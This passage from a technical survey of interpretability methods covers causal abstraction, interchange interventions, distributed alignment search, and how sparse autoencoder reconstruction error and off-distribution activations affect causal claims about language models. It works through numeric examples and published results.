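Definitions of abstraction differ on whether the map must give every low-level setting a high-level value. Beckers and Halpern require this, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the map be undefined for some settings, so a researcher can exclude (7, 0) by not translating it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes constructive abstraction as concerning interventions constrained by what the model does on its inputs, whereas exact transformations in general can include other interventions.

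One could also keep the simpler model by changing the map. If $S$ stands for $h_1 + h_2 - 10\,\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 5)$, then (7, 0) maps to −13, and the condition holds for every vector. The new map agrees with the plain sum on all ordinary inputs. This may be fine for a natural-mechanism claim, but it would be misleading for a claim about what happens when someone adds 3 to $h_1$.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

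An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. The base is the input whose computation is edited, and the source is the input that supplies the value. When the intervention is made in the network, it is called activation patching. The corresponding swap is made in the simpler model, and *interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the simpler model give the same output.

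Neurons are often the wrong units to swap. In a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being "same" or "different", Geiger and others could not match groups of neurons to the obvious algorithm, but could do so after rotating the activation space. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly simplified, it replaces the base activation with

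$$\hat{h} = A^{-1}\left((I - D)\,A\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,A\,h_{\text{source}}\right)$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $D$ selects the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts $A$ until the network gives the answers that the simpler model predicts after a swap. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new swaps.

In the small network, a suitable rotation has one coordinate for the sum of the hidden neurons and another for their difference. Swapping the sum from (2, 5) into (5, 0) gives (6, 1), which has the source's sum and the base's difference. But no input produces (6, 1). This activation turns on the hidden pathway, and the network outputs 0 instead of the predicted 1. So a swap between two natural activations can give a divergent one. Grant and colleagues found that distributed alignment search also produces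 activations outside the natural distribution in a real language model.

This swap gives the wrong output on 70 of the 1,296 pairs of base and source inputs, for an interchange accuracy of 94.6%. All 70 failures have $h_1$ above 5. Accuracy is 100% if we exclude swaps with $h_1$ above 5, or if we swap both neurons together. All three accuracies are correct for the same network and variable, and they differ because we changed which swaps we counted or which neurons we swapped.

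### When the map is an autoencoder

SAE latents don't have separate groups of neurons either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handle overlapping variables by first rewriting the activation in new coordinates. They prove that the result is always an exact transformation if the rewriting is a bijection, which pairs each activation with exactly one setting of the new coordinates and vice versa. A rotation is a bijection, but an SAE's encoder isn't, because it maps many activations to the same latents.

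Treating the reconstruction error as an extra variable solves only part of the problem. The latents and the error together determine the activation, since $x = D(z) + e$, but most combinations of the two don't come from encoding any activation. Writing such a combination into the network and encoding the result gives different latents from the ones chosen.

Full substitution shows this in the earlier three-dimensional example. The encoder gives latent 1 the value 3.5 for the original activation, (4, 3, 1), but 3 for the reconstruction, (3.5, 3, 0). The substitution was supposed to leave the latent unchanged, but it changed the latent's value as measured by the encoder. Keeping the error avoids this problem in this example. Setting latent 1 to 1 then produces (1.5, 3, 1), for which the encoder also gives latent 1 the value 1.

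Overlap between latents also causes problems, even when the reconstruction error is kept. The new variables should be modular: setting two of them in either order should give the same result, and setting one twice should be the same as making only the later edit. Suppose zeroing a "Rome" latent lowers an "Italy" latent by 2, editing the Italy latent doesn't affect the Rome latent, and we encode the activation again before each edit. If we set Italy to 5 and then zero Rome, Italy ends up at 3. In the opposite order, it ends up at 5, so "Rome absent and Italy at 5" could mean either of two interventions.

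Only an approximate version of the condition remains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues replace the equation with a score, which requires a measure of how similar the two end states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Beckers and others had instead used the largest discrepancy. The choice of statistic matters a great deal if failures are rare but severe.

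A poor score for an SAE may mean that the hypothesis about Rome is wrong or that the reconstruction lost something later layers need. Scoring the same edits with and without the reconstruction error added back would help distinguish these explanations. A good score supports treating the latent as an approximate variable for the stated edits, provided that encoding the edited activation returns roughly the values the researcher tried to set.

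### Any algorithm in any network

The freedom to choose the map turns out to be a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any bijection at each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
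- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. This almost surely holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and still leave one unused in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

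None of these requires the network to work like the algorithm. The theorem covers the kind of intervention researchers usually test, in which the values come from other inputs, including inputs that are themselves under intervention. Roughly, the proof works because each activation comes from only one input, so the map can act as a lookup table. The map puts the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else in the unused coordinates, then sends each swapped combination to an activation that gives the required output.

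A lookup table could exist without anyone being able to learn it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The most flexible was a reversible neural network, a bijection that need not be linear. In the task of comparing two pairs, it reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names are in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the flexible map, interchange accuracy was 100% on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy throughout training.

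The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which these untrained models do not, so the experiments go beyond the cases it covers. A network with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the algorithm must have come from the map. Linear maps were a much better test. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

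A researcher who uses only linear maps will miss anything the network represents non-linearly, but if non-linear maps are allowed, success is very weak evidence. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers may miss little by using only linear maps on language models. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions.

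### Does the abstraction predict anything new?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and relate it to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only means that one can map physical states onto its states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causal structure would solve this problem, but the theorem suggests that it doesn't.

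They nevertheless keep the permissive definition of implementation. A strange map still gives perfect control over the network in the cases it covers, which is enough if control is all one wants from a causal explanation. They think the map fails as an explanation because we also want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't tested. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether the items in each pair are the same, we can predict that the child will succeed with arrows too, but a map built separately for each tested input gives us no basis for predictions about new inputs.

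This seems right, and Sutter and colleagues' own results support it. The flexible map's interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle variations on a task. Their claim that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps is less convincing, because it holds for only one algorithm, in which the network supposedly copies its first input and does everything else in one step. The maps for the other algorithms were far too easy to learn.

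Yet linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A direction elsewhere in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single coordinate, and swapping that coordinate between sentences makes gender appear to control the verb.

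For example, suppose the activation has two entries, (gender, number), and the model outputs "is" when the number entry is negative and "are" when it is positive. The activation is (−3, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (3, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". The map's coordinate runs at 45 degrees to both axes, so copying its value from the second sentence into the first adds 3 to both entries and gives (0, 2). The model now outputs "are", though it never uses gender to choose a verb.

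This is a fat-handed intervention on gender, because it also changes number directly. The abstraction test doesn't detect the fault, since the map itself defines the variable. Changing the gender neuron alone would expose the fault, but in a real network nobody has labelled that neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition in language models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

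An SAE latent could have the same fault, because its encoder reads one direction and its decoder writes another. SAEs have an advantage over distributed alignment search because their training rewards accurate reconstruction instead of a particular answer after an edit. A latent that reads gender and writes something unrelated would make the reconstruction worse. But if two properties usually occur together in text, one latent may well write both. Researchers can also reintroduce the problem by searching through millions of latents for one whose edit gives the expected answer.

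### What a confidence interval can certify

Interchange accuracy is normally an average over a sample of swaps, so some of it is luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to put rigorous bounds on such averages. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The guarantee concerns the average score

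$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. People often check the results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, which makes the interval less reliable than its stated confidence level. Asiaee's intervals stay valid no matter how often people check, but they are wider. With the simplest method, 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin grows from about 1.9 percentage points to 4.6. A second method adapts to how much the scores vary, and in these experiments it often needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a high score. Researchers can also search for failures deliberately, as long as they reweight the results to match $\Pi$.

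Agreement can depend heavily on the choice of $\Pi$. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the compressed and original networks under random swaps. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 98.4% of the time, and 342 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 95%. When each unit had a 50% chance, the same two networks agreed only 55.9% of the time.

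Even the high score is weak evidence that the compression kept the right structure, because keeping 256 units at random gave 95.4% agreement under the milder swaps. Presumably, many of those swaps changed too little to alter either network's answer.

Asiaee states that the method estimates a causal quantity but can't establish whether the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. More samples from $\Pi$ make the average over $\Pi$ more precise, but they provide no information about activations that $\Pi$ never produces, or about whether a swap labelled "gender" also changed number. In the small network with the hidden pathway, a very large sample would certify an accuracy close to 94.6% for swaps of the sum, but it wouldn't show that every failure involves an activation that no input produces.

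One could even certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got on untrained language models, with a narrow interval and a valid guarantee, although those models had never learned the task.

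## How much reconstruction error changes the output

Dropping the reconstruction error can distort the measured effect of a latent. The most direct way to find out how much dropping it changes a real language model's output is to replace the whole activation with its reconstruction.

### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

Almost any change to an activation changes the output somewhat, so the effect of a reconstruction error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. If the SAE's errors were random, substituting either vector should change the output by about the same amount.

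Gurnee tested SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. The activations at every token position were replaced, one layer at a time, with either the SAE reconstructions or the random vectors. The KL divergence from the unedited network was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random vectors, and the increase in cross-entropy was 2 to 4 times as large. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the KL ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because replacing one sublayer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

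Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but Gurnee found that the damage came from their direction rather than their length. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, gave a KL of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse. One commenter pointed out that this rules out only uniform shrinkage. If two latents should be 10 and 4 but come out as 9 and 2, the reconstruction points in the wrong direction, and rescaling the whole vector won't fix it.

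Another possibility was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resemble one another and add up, unlike independent random errors. To test this, Gurnee made each substitution at only one token per passage, across 16,000 passages. This changed the output less overall, but the reconstruction's KL at that token was still more than twice the random vector's. The same was true at the next token, except when the substitution was in the last layer.

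The effect varies widely around these averages. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. Rare tokens weren't worse than common ones on average, but tokens with a large gap between the two kinds of damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too.

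The main objection in the comments was that the random vectors were too mild a comparison. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading only slightly, and such small changes may have little effect on later layers. An error along a few feature directions would change a few readings by a lot. On this view, Gurnee's result could even be weak evidence *for* SAEs, since we would expect it if they had found the right directions but got the values slightly wrong. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be much worse than random, and many weren't. Another commenter suggested that reconstructions leave some features out entirely, which Gurnee thought was probably part of the explanation.

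A third commenter tried to replicate the result on the first two layers of two small models. At GPT-2's first attention layer, random changes did much more damage than in Gurnee's experiment. The commenter had matched cosine similarity instead of distance, and suggested that the result might depend on the size of the error.

### The choice of random baseline

For a small change $\delta$ to an activation, the KL divergence is approximately

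$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and a uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions, the average is $\varepsilon^2\,\text{tr}(F)/2d$. If we instead draw directions that vary as natural activations do, with covariance $\Sigma$, the average is roughly $\varepsilon^2\,\text{tr}(F\Sigma)/(2\,\text{tr}\,\Sigma)$. The two can be very different when activations vary most in the directions that matter most.

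Suppose an activation has ten dimensions. The output responds equally to the first two and ignores the other eight, and the first two contain 80% of the natural variance. A uniformly random change has on average 20% of its squared length in the first two dimensions, while a covariance-matched change has about 80%, so a matched change of the same size causes about four times the KL. An SAE error that also has 80% of its squared length there would look about four times worse than the random baseline but no worse than the covariance-matched one.

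Gurnee had listed this as a possible explanation, and Lee and Heimersheim tested it later in 2024 in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had also matched the covariance, but it moved each activation *towards* another one. That partly subtracts the original activation, which changes the output more than other moves of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this by using two new kinds of direction: the difference between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text.

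They first confirmed Gurnee's gap for uniformly random directions. With either new baseline, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two nearly matched for SAEs with various numbers of active latents, but how closely they matched varied considerably from layer to layer.

Gurnee's result is therefore best understood as evidence that SAE errors lie in directions the network uses, not that they are unusually harmful for their size. Adding the difference between two real activations changes the content the network receives, giving it a little more of one context and a little less of another. If dropping the reconstruction error disturbs the network about as much, patching in a reconstruction still has a substantial side effect.

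Equal averages also don't show whether the very bad reconstructions that Gurnee found are equally common under the matched baseline. Lee and Heimersheim mostly report means and acknowledge that doing so may oversimplify.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

Random baselines measure how much damage the error does, but not what it contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error $e$ from the original activation $x$. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. They fitted a matrix $B$ to make $Bx$ as close as possible to $e$, then checked the fit on held-out activations.

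In round figures, about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size could be predicted. Across SAEs and layers, a linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a similar prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

SAEs therefore tend to miss the same parts of the activation each time. In the earlier three-dimensional example, which is an extreme case, the SAE never reconstructs the third coordinate, so that part of the error is an exact linear function of $x$. Engels and colleagues checked that shrinkage alone did not explain their result. If every reconstruction were only too short, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

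The non-linear error is the part of the error that $Bx$ misses. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider with the number of active latents held fixed, while the linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part includes features that a larger SAE would learn, while the non-linear part mostly doesn't. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest.

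Both the linear and non-linear parts of the reconstruction error affect the output. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The whole error is a fixed function of the activation, so it isn't random in the usual sense, and running the same prompt again gives exactly the same error.

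Testing more prompts doesn't remove a shift that dropping the reconstruction error causes on every prompt. Suppose that dropping the error lowers the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" by 0.5 on every prompt about Italian landmarks, plus an amount that varies between prompts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard error of the average is 0.1 over 100 prompts and 0.01 over 10,000, but in both cases the average logit difference is still about 0.5 too low.

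SAE training pushes the average error over all the training text towards zero, because the decoder's constant term can absorb any overall offset. But the linear part of the error changes with the activation, so it can easily have a consistent direction on a narrow set of prompts, such as ones about landmarks.

Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs reconstruct badly mostly the same tokens that small SAEs do, so a second, larger SAE does not provide an independent check.

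### The loss after substitution

When Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with SAE reconstructions five sixths of the way through the network, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. This is still a useful reference point for a very large network. They also found that their formulas for predicting the squared reconstruction error fitted much better with a constant term, a floor that larger SAEs wouldn't get below. They suggested that activations may contain structure, or unstructured noise, that SAEs can't capture. The non-linear error that Engels and colleagues found may be part of this floor.

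The damage also depends on the text. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained only on 128-token passages. On longer passages, reconstruction got much worse, especially in the early layers. The unedited network answered 41.9% of a set of long reading questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to around zero with reconstructions in an early layer. With reconstructions in the later layers, it kept about two thirds of its original accuracy. On a benchmark with shorter prompts, early substitutions did little harm and late ones did more. The loss measured on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to the loss on another, even for the same SAE.

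Newer SAEs do better on ordinary text. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss increase of 0.10 nats for a standard SAE with 64 active latents at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. That lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%. This result isn't directly comparable with the GPT-4 result, because GPT-4 is far larger and Gao and colleagues found that larger networks need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy.

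Substituting reconstructions at several layers does far more damage than substituting at one. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) put public SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B and measured a loss of 3.55 nats with three SAEs at once and 7.83 with seven. At the higher loss, the typical probability of the correct token is about 0.04%, so the network can hardly predict text at all. This is why studies that trace effects through many SAEs usually add the reconstruction errors back in.

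Chen and colleagues reduced these losses by fine-tuning the network, adding a small trainable correction to its weight matrices and leaving the SAEs unchanged. With single SAEs on Gemma 2 models, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap between the loss with the reconstruction and the original loss, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. In Llama, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven.

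However, fine-tuning changes the network the researcher set out to study. The later layers learn to compensate for the SAE's errors, and may do so through computations that the original network doesn't use. Edits to the fine-tuned network therefore support claims about that network. Extending those claims to the original requires further evidence, such as finding that the same edit, with the SAE's reconstruction error added back, has the same effect in both networks.

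### Training on the network's output

Changing how the SAE is trained can also lower the loss. Standard training penalises every part of the reconstruction error in proportion to its squared length, whether or not that part affects the network's output. In 2024 Braun and others introduced *end-to-end* SAEs, which are instead trained to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and patched networks. With the same number of active latents, these SAEs increase the loss less than standard SAEs do.

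End-to-end SAEs are attractive for causal work because they can use fewer latents for variation that barely affects the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they gave fewer latents to one high-variance direction. At positions after the first token, replacing the network's values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output. A standard SAE assigns latents to such a direction just because activations vary a lot along it.

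A reconstruction can match the network's output without matching its computation. Suppose that on most text, later layers use only the sum of two coordinates $a$ and $b$. The reconstruction could replace $(3, 1)$ with $(4, 0)$ and the KL divergence would be zero, although both coordinates are wrong. If the network uses $a$ alone on some rarer kind of text, the same error will change the output there. Training would correct this only if it included enough of that text.

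There is some evidence that this happens in practice. The survey reports that SAEs trained only on the output vary from seed to seed and route the computation differently through later layers. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations further and further in the direction of the end-to-end SAEs' error. The output changed little at first, then changed sharply from a distance of about 50. (Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.) For standard SAEs, the curve of output change against distance stayed close to the covariance-matched baseline. End-to-end training seems to have found reconstructions that are far from the original activation but happen to lie where the difference has little effect on the output.

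Lee and Heimersheim also found that the latents of end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more than those of standard SAEs. They had expected a larger effect because training had selected the end-to-end latents for their relevance to the output. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents, the latents of the SAE trained purely on the network's output had the least effect. This comparison may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the network's performance with the same number of latents.

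The usual remedy is to train on more than the final output. Braun and others' preferred version also penalises errors in later layers' activations, which makes it harder for the reconstruction to produce the right output through different computations. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) combined KL with squared error for only the last 25 million training tokens. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training.

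Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE, adapting the network and adding a small linear correction each recovered much of the lost performance, but combining them brought little further improvement. Even a rank-2 correction, which can change the activation along only two directions, achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from one simple, systematic fault in standard SAEs. This makes it more plausible that a short fine-tune mostly corrects the reconstruction rather than introducing a new computation. But fine-tuning doesn't necessarily improve the latents. On SAEBench, it raised some scores and lowered others, including one for removing a spurious correlation by zeroing latents.

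Transcoders raise the same problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compares several methods on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper's own method, which splits up the network's weights instead of its activations, held up better than end-to-end methods when the evaluation set-up differed from the one used in training. We would expect this if end-to-end training relies partly on the exact conditions used in training. A faithful copy of a component should work in any set-up where the component works.

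### Lower loss than the original network

Patching in an SAE's reconstruction can even improve the network's text predictions. Zeng and colleagues propose a method that chooses a layer for each token and writes the reconstruction back at that layer. With 64 active latents, the method lowered the loss by 0.20 nats relative to the unedited network, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 22% and corresponds to a loss-recovered score of 103%.

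Zeng and colleagues argue that the reconstruction removes parts of the activation that don't help with the prediction. The choice of layer may be a simpler part of the explanation, because it depends on the correct answer. The method picks the layer whose activation matters most for the probability of the *actual* next token. As they point out, the activation itself comes from an ordinary run, but using the correct answer to choose where to edit gives the method an unusual advantage.

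A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss does not mean better fidelity. If patching in a reconstruction lowers the loss by 0.20 nats, the output distribution must have changed, and its KL divergence from the unedited network's distribution must be above zero. A claim about the network's natural mechanism has to cover the network's mistakes too, so an edit that removes some of them also removes part of what the researcher wanted to explain.

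Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct the same data with zero error, even if all the activations lie along a single line. Two of these SAEs can have directions that are nearly orthogonal to each other.

Suppose every activation is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. An SAE could have the decoder directions $(0.17, 0.98)$ and $(0.17, -0.98)$. With both latents at 2.88, the second coordinates cancel and the reconstruction is $(1, 0)$. If a researcher zeroes the first latent, the activation becomes $(0.5, -2.84)$, which is almost three times as long as before and points mostly in a direction that no natural activation has. Adding the reconstruction error back makes no difference, because the error is zero.

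Experiments also suggest that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents match real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that, in many settings, SAEs had similar reconstruction scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

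### Designing a size-matched null

The dispute over Gurnee's baseline shows that matching the size of a random change isn't enough to make it a fair comparison. In their November 2026 study of image classifiers, Kousar and Zia made a more careful comparison by using shuffled versions of each edit as a null.

Kousar and Zia shuffled each edit in ten ways, because a single shuffle can mislead. With one shuffle, the real edit to the first block of the classifier Swin-T seemed to reduce accuracy by 1.65 percentage points more than the shuffled edit did. With ten shuffles, the difference was 0.32 points.

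Shuffling can also be too disruptive, since it may move a large number into an entry that is normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled edits caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real edit. To check for this, Kousar and Zia used a second null that keeps every number in its place but flips about half of the signs. The two nulls gave nearly the same result for MambaVision. This check would be important in language models too, where a few entries of the residual stream can be far larger than the rest.

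They also tested for equality directly, because failing to find a significant difference between the real and shuffled edits could just mean that the experiment was too small. Before the main runs, they decided to treat a difference within 0.10 points as negligible. For the smallest MambaVision model, the whole 90% interval fell inside that margin. However, the damage from a single block averaged only 0.34 points in that model, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so a small absolute difference was easier to achieve. Relative to the damage, what the block had computed mattered about as much in the MambaVision model as in Swin-T.

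For a reconstruction, the change to compare against is the removal of $e$. Several nulls have the same length but answer different questions:

| Random change of the same length as $e$ | What it also preserves | What greater damage from the real error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random direction | Nothing else | The error lies in directions to which the output is unusually sensitive |
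| Difference between two other activations | Typical directions of natural variation | The error is worse than ordinary variation of that size |
| $e$ with its signs flipped at random | The size of each entry | The pattern of signs across entries matters |
| The error from another token, rescaled | Typical directions of this SAE's errors | The error's relation to this particular activation matters |

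Comparing the effect of a token's own reconstruction error with that of another token's error is especially relevant to causal claims. If the other token's error degrades the output just as much, most of the damage comes from disturbing the network in the directions that this SAE tends to get wrong. If the token's own error does more damage, leaving it out probably removes something the network was using on this prompt.

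Studies that substitute reconstructions at several layers need a random-error baseline that preserves any alignment between the errors at different layers. When Kousar and Zia perturbed all the attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model at once, accuracy fell by 4.22 points with a separate shuffle for each block, but by 7.81 when blocks in the same stage shared a shuffle. Sharing the shuffle preserves any alignment between the perturbations, so they can add up as the real ones do. The real edits lowered accuracy by even more, about 20.6 points. SAE errors at different layers may well be aligned too, since they tend to be large on the same tokens. If so, comparing them with independent random errors at each layer would make even an ordinary set of SAEs look unusually harmful.

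## Activations the network does not produce by itself

A change in the output shows that later layers responded to an edit, but not that they processed the edited activation as they would one from ordinary text. Researchers express this worry by calling an edit "off-distribution", but the term covers several properties, and an activation can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of "off-distribution"

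Take a stated set of inputs and record the activation that each one produces at a given layer. An edited activation $x$ could then be off-distribution in any of these senses:

| Sense | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Outside the support | Some small ball around $x$ has probability zero |
| In a low-density region | The probability density $p(x)$ is below a chosen cutoff |
| Outside the convex hull | $x$ is not a weighted average of the recorded activations, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one |
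| Unreachable | No allowed input produces exactly $x$ |

Suppose that activations from prompts about Rome fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and activations from prompts about Paris fill a disc of radius 1 around (4, 0).

| Edited activation | In the Rome disc? | In either disc? | In the convex hull of both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.9) | No | No | Yes |
| (4, 0) | No | Yes | Yes |
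| (0, 1.5) | No | No | No |

Grant and colleagues define divergence relative to a class. When an edit is meant to make the network treat the input as class K, the edited activation is divergent if it lies outside the support for class K. By this definition, (4, 0) is divergent if the edit was meant to produce "Rome", even though prompts about Paris regularly produce (4, 0). Whether an activation is divergent also depends on which prompts we include. If prompts about Milan fill a disc around (2, 0), adding them makes (2, 0) natural without any change to the network.

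The filled discs are an idealisation. Real activations are separate points that steering almost never hits exactly, so strictly speaking, nearly every edit is both unreachable and outside the support. The practical question is how close the edited activation comes to a natural one, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. In their experiments, steered activations were far from any activation a single token would have produced at the same position. Even under strong steering, though, the nearest of these was usually the one produced by the token already there.

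Another weakness of a density cutoff is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is 5 at $x = 0.1$ but only 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. Squaring loses no information here, but $x = 0.9$ now looks unusual. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues on these grounds that low density is an unreliable sign of an anomaly even when the density model is exact. Rotations and other linear changes of coordinates do not cause this problem because they multiply every density by the same factor.

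An activation can have high probability density and still be atypical. A Gaussian distribution is densest at its mean, but in hundreds of dimensions almost no samples fall near it. Replacing an activation with its average over the dataset can therefore give a high-density vector unlike any activation the network produces by itself.

The convex hull is even less useful in high dimensions, because ordinary new data nearly always falls outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that a new point drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball probably lies outside the hull of a sample drawn the same way, unless the sample has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is roughly $10^{113}$ points. They also tested a trained image classifier's representations of photographs,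 and found that 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million others when they used 10 randomly chosen dimensions, but only 1% did when they used 30.

The chance that a new activation falls inside the convex hull of the sampled ones depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. That dimension can be high even if the activations lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, or even one, because the surface may bend through many. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that with fewer samples than dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A test based on the hull of 2,000 activations with 4,096 entries each would therefore reject natural activations as well as edited ones.

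The hull can also be too generous. If the natural activations form a ring, the empty centre is inside their hull.

### Why patching creates new combinations

Copying some coordinates from one natural activation into another can produce a vector that no input produces. Grant and colleagues prove this first for a disc of radius $r$ and centre $c$. Let two points in the disc be $c + u$ and $c + v$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $c + (u_1, v_2)$, whose squared distance from the centre is

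$$u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc, the patched point's squared distance from the centre is $2r^2$. Its distance is therefore $\sqrt{2}\,r$, or about $1.41r$.

That is the worst case. For two points drawn uniformly from the disc, the mixture falls outside with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5%. In a ball with 768 dimensions, swapping half of the coordinates puts the mixture outside nearly half the time, but typically by only 1 or 2% of the radius.

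The general theorem says which sets never have this problem. A set $M$ is *patch-closed* if mixing any two of its members, with any choice of coordinates, always gives another member. Let $I_i$ be the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes somewhere in $M$. A non-empty $M$ is patch-closed exactly when

$$M = I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_d$$

so that every combination of the allowed values is present.

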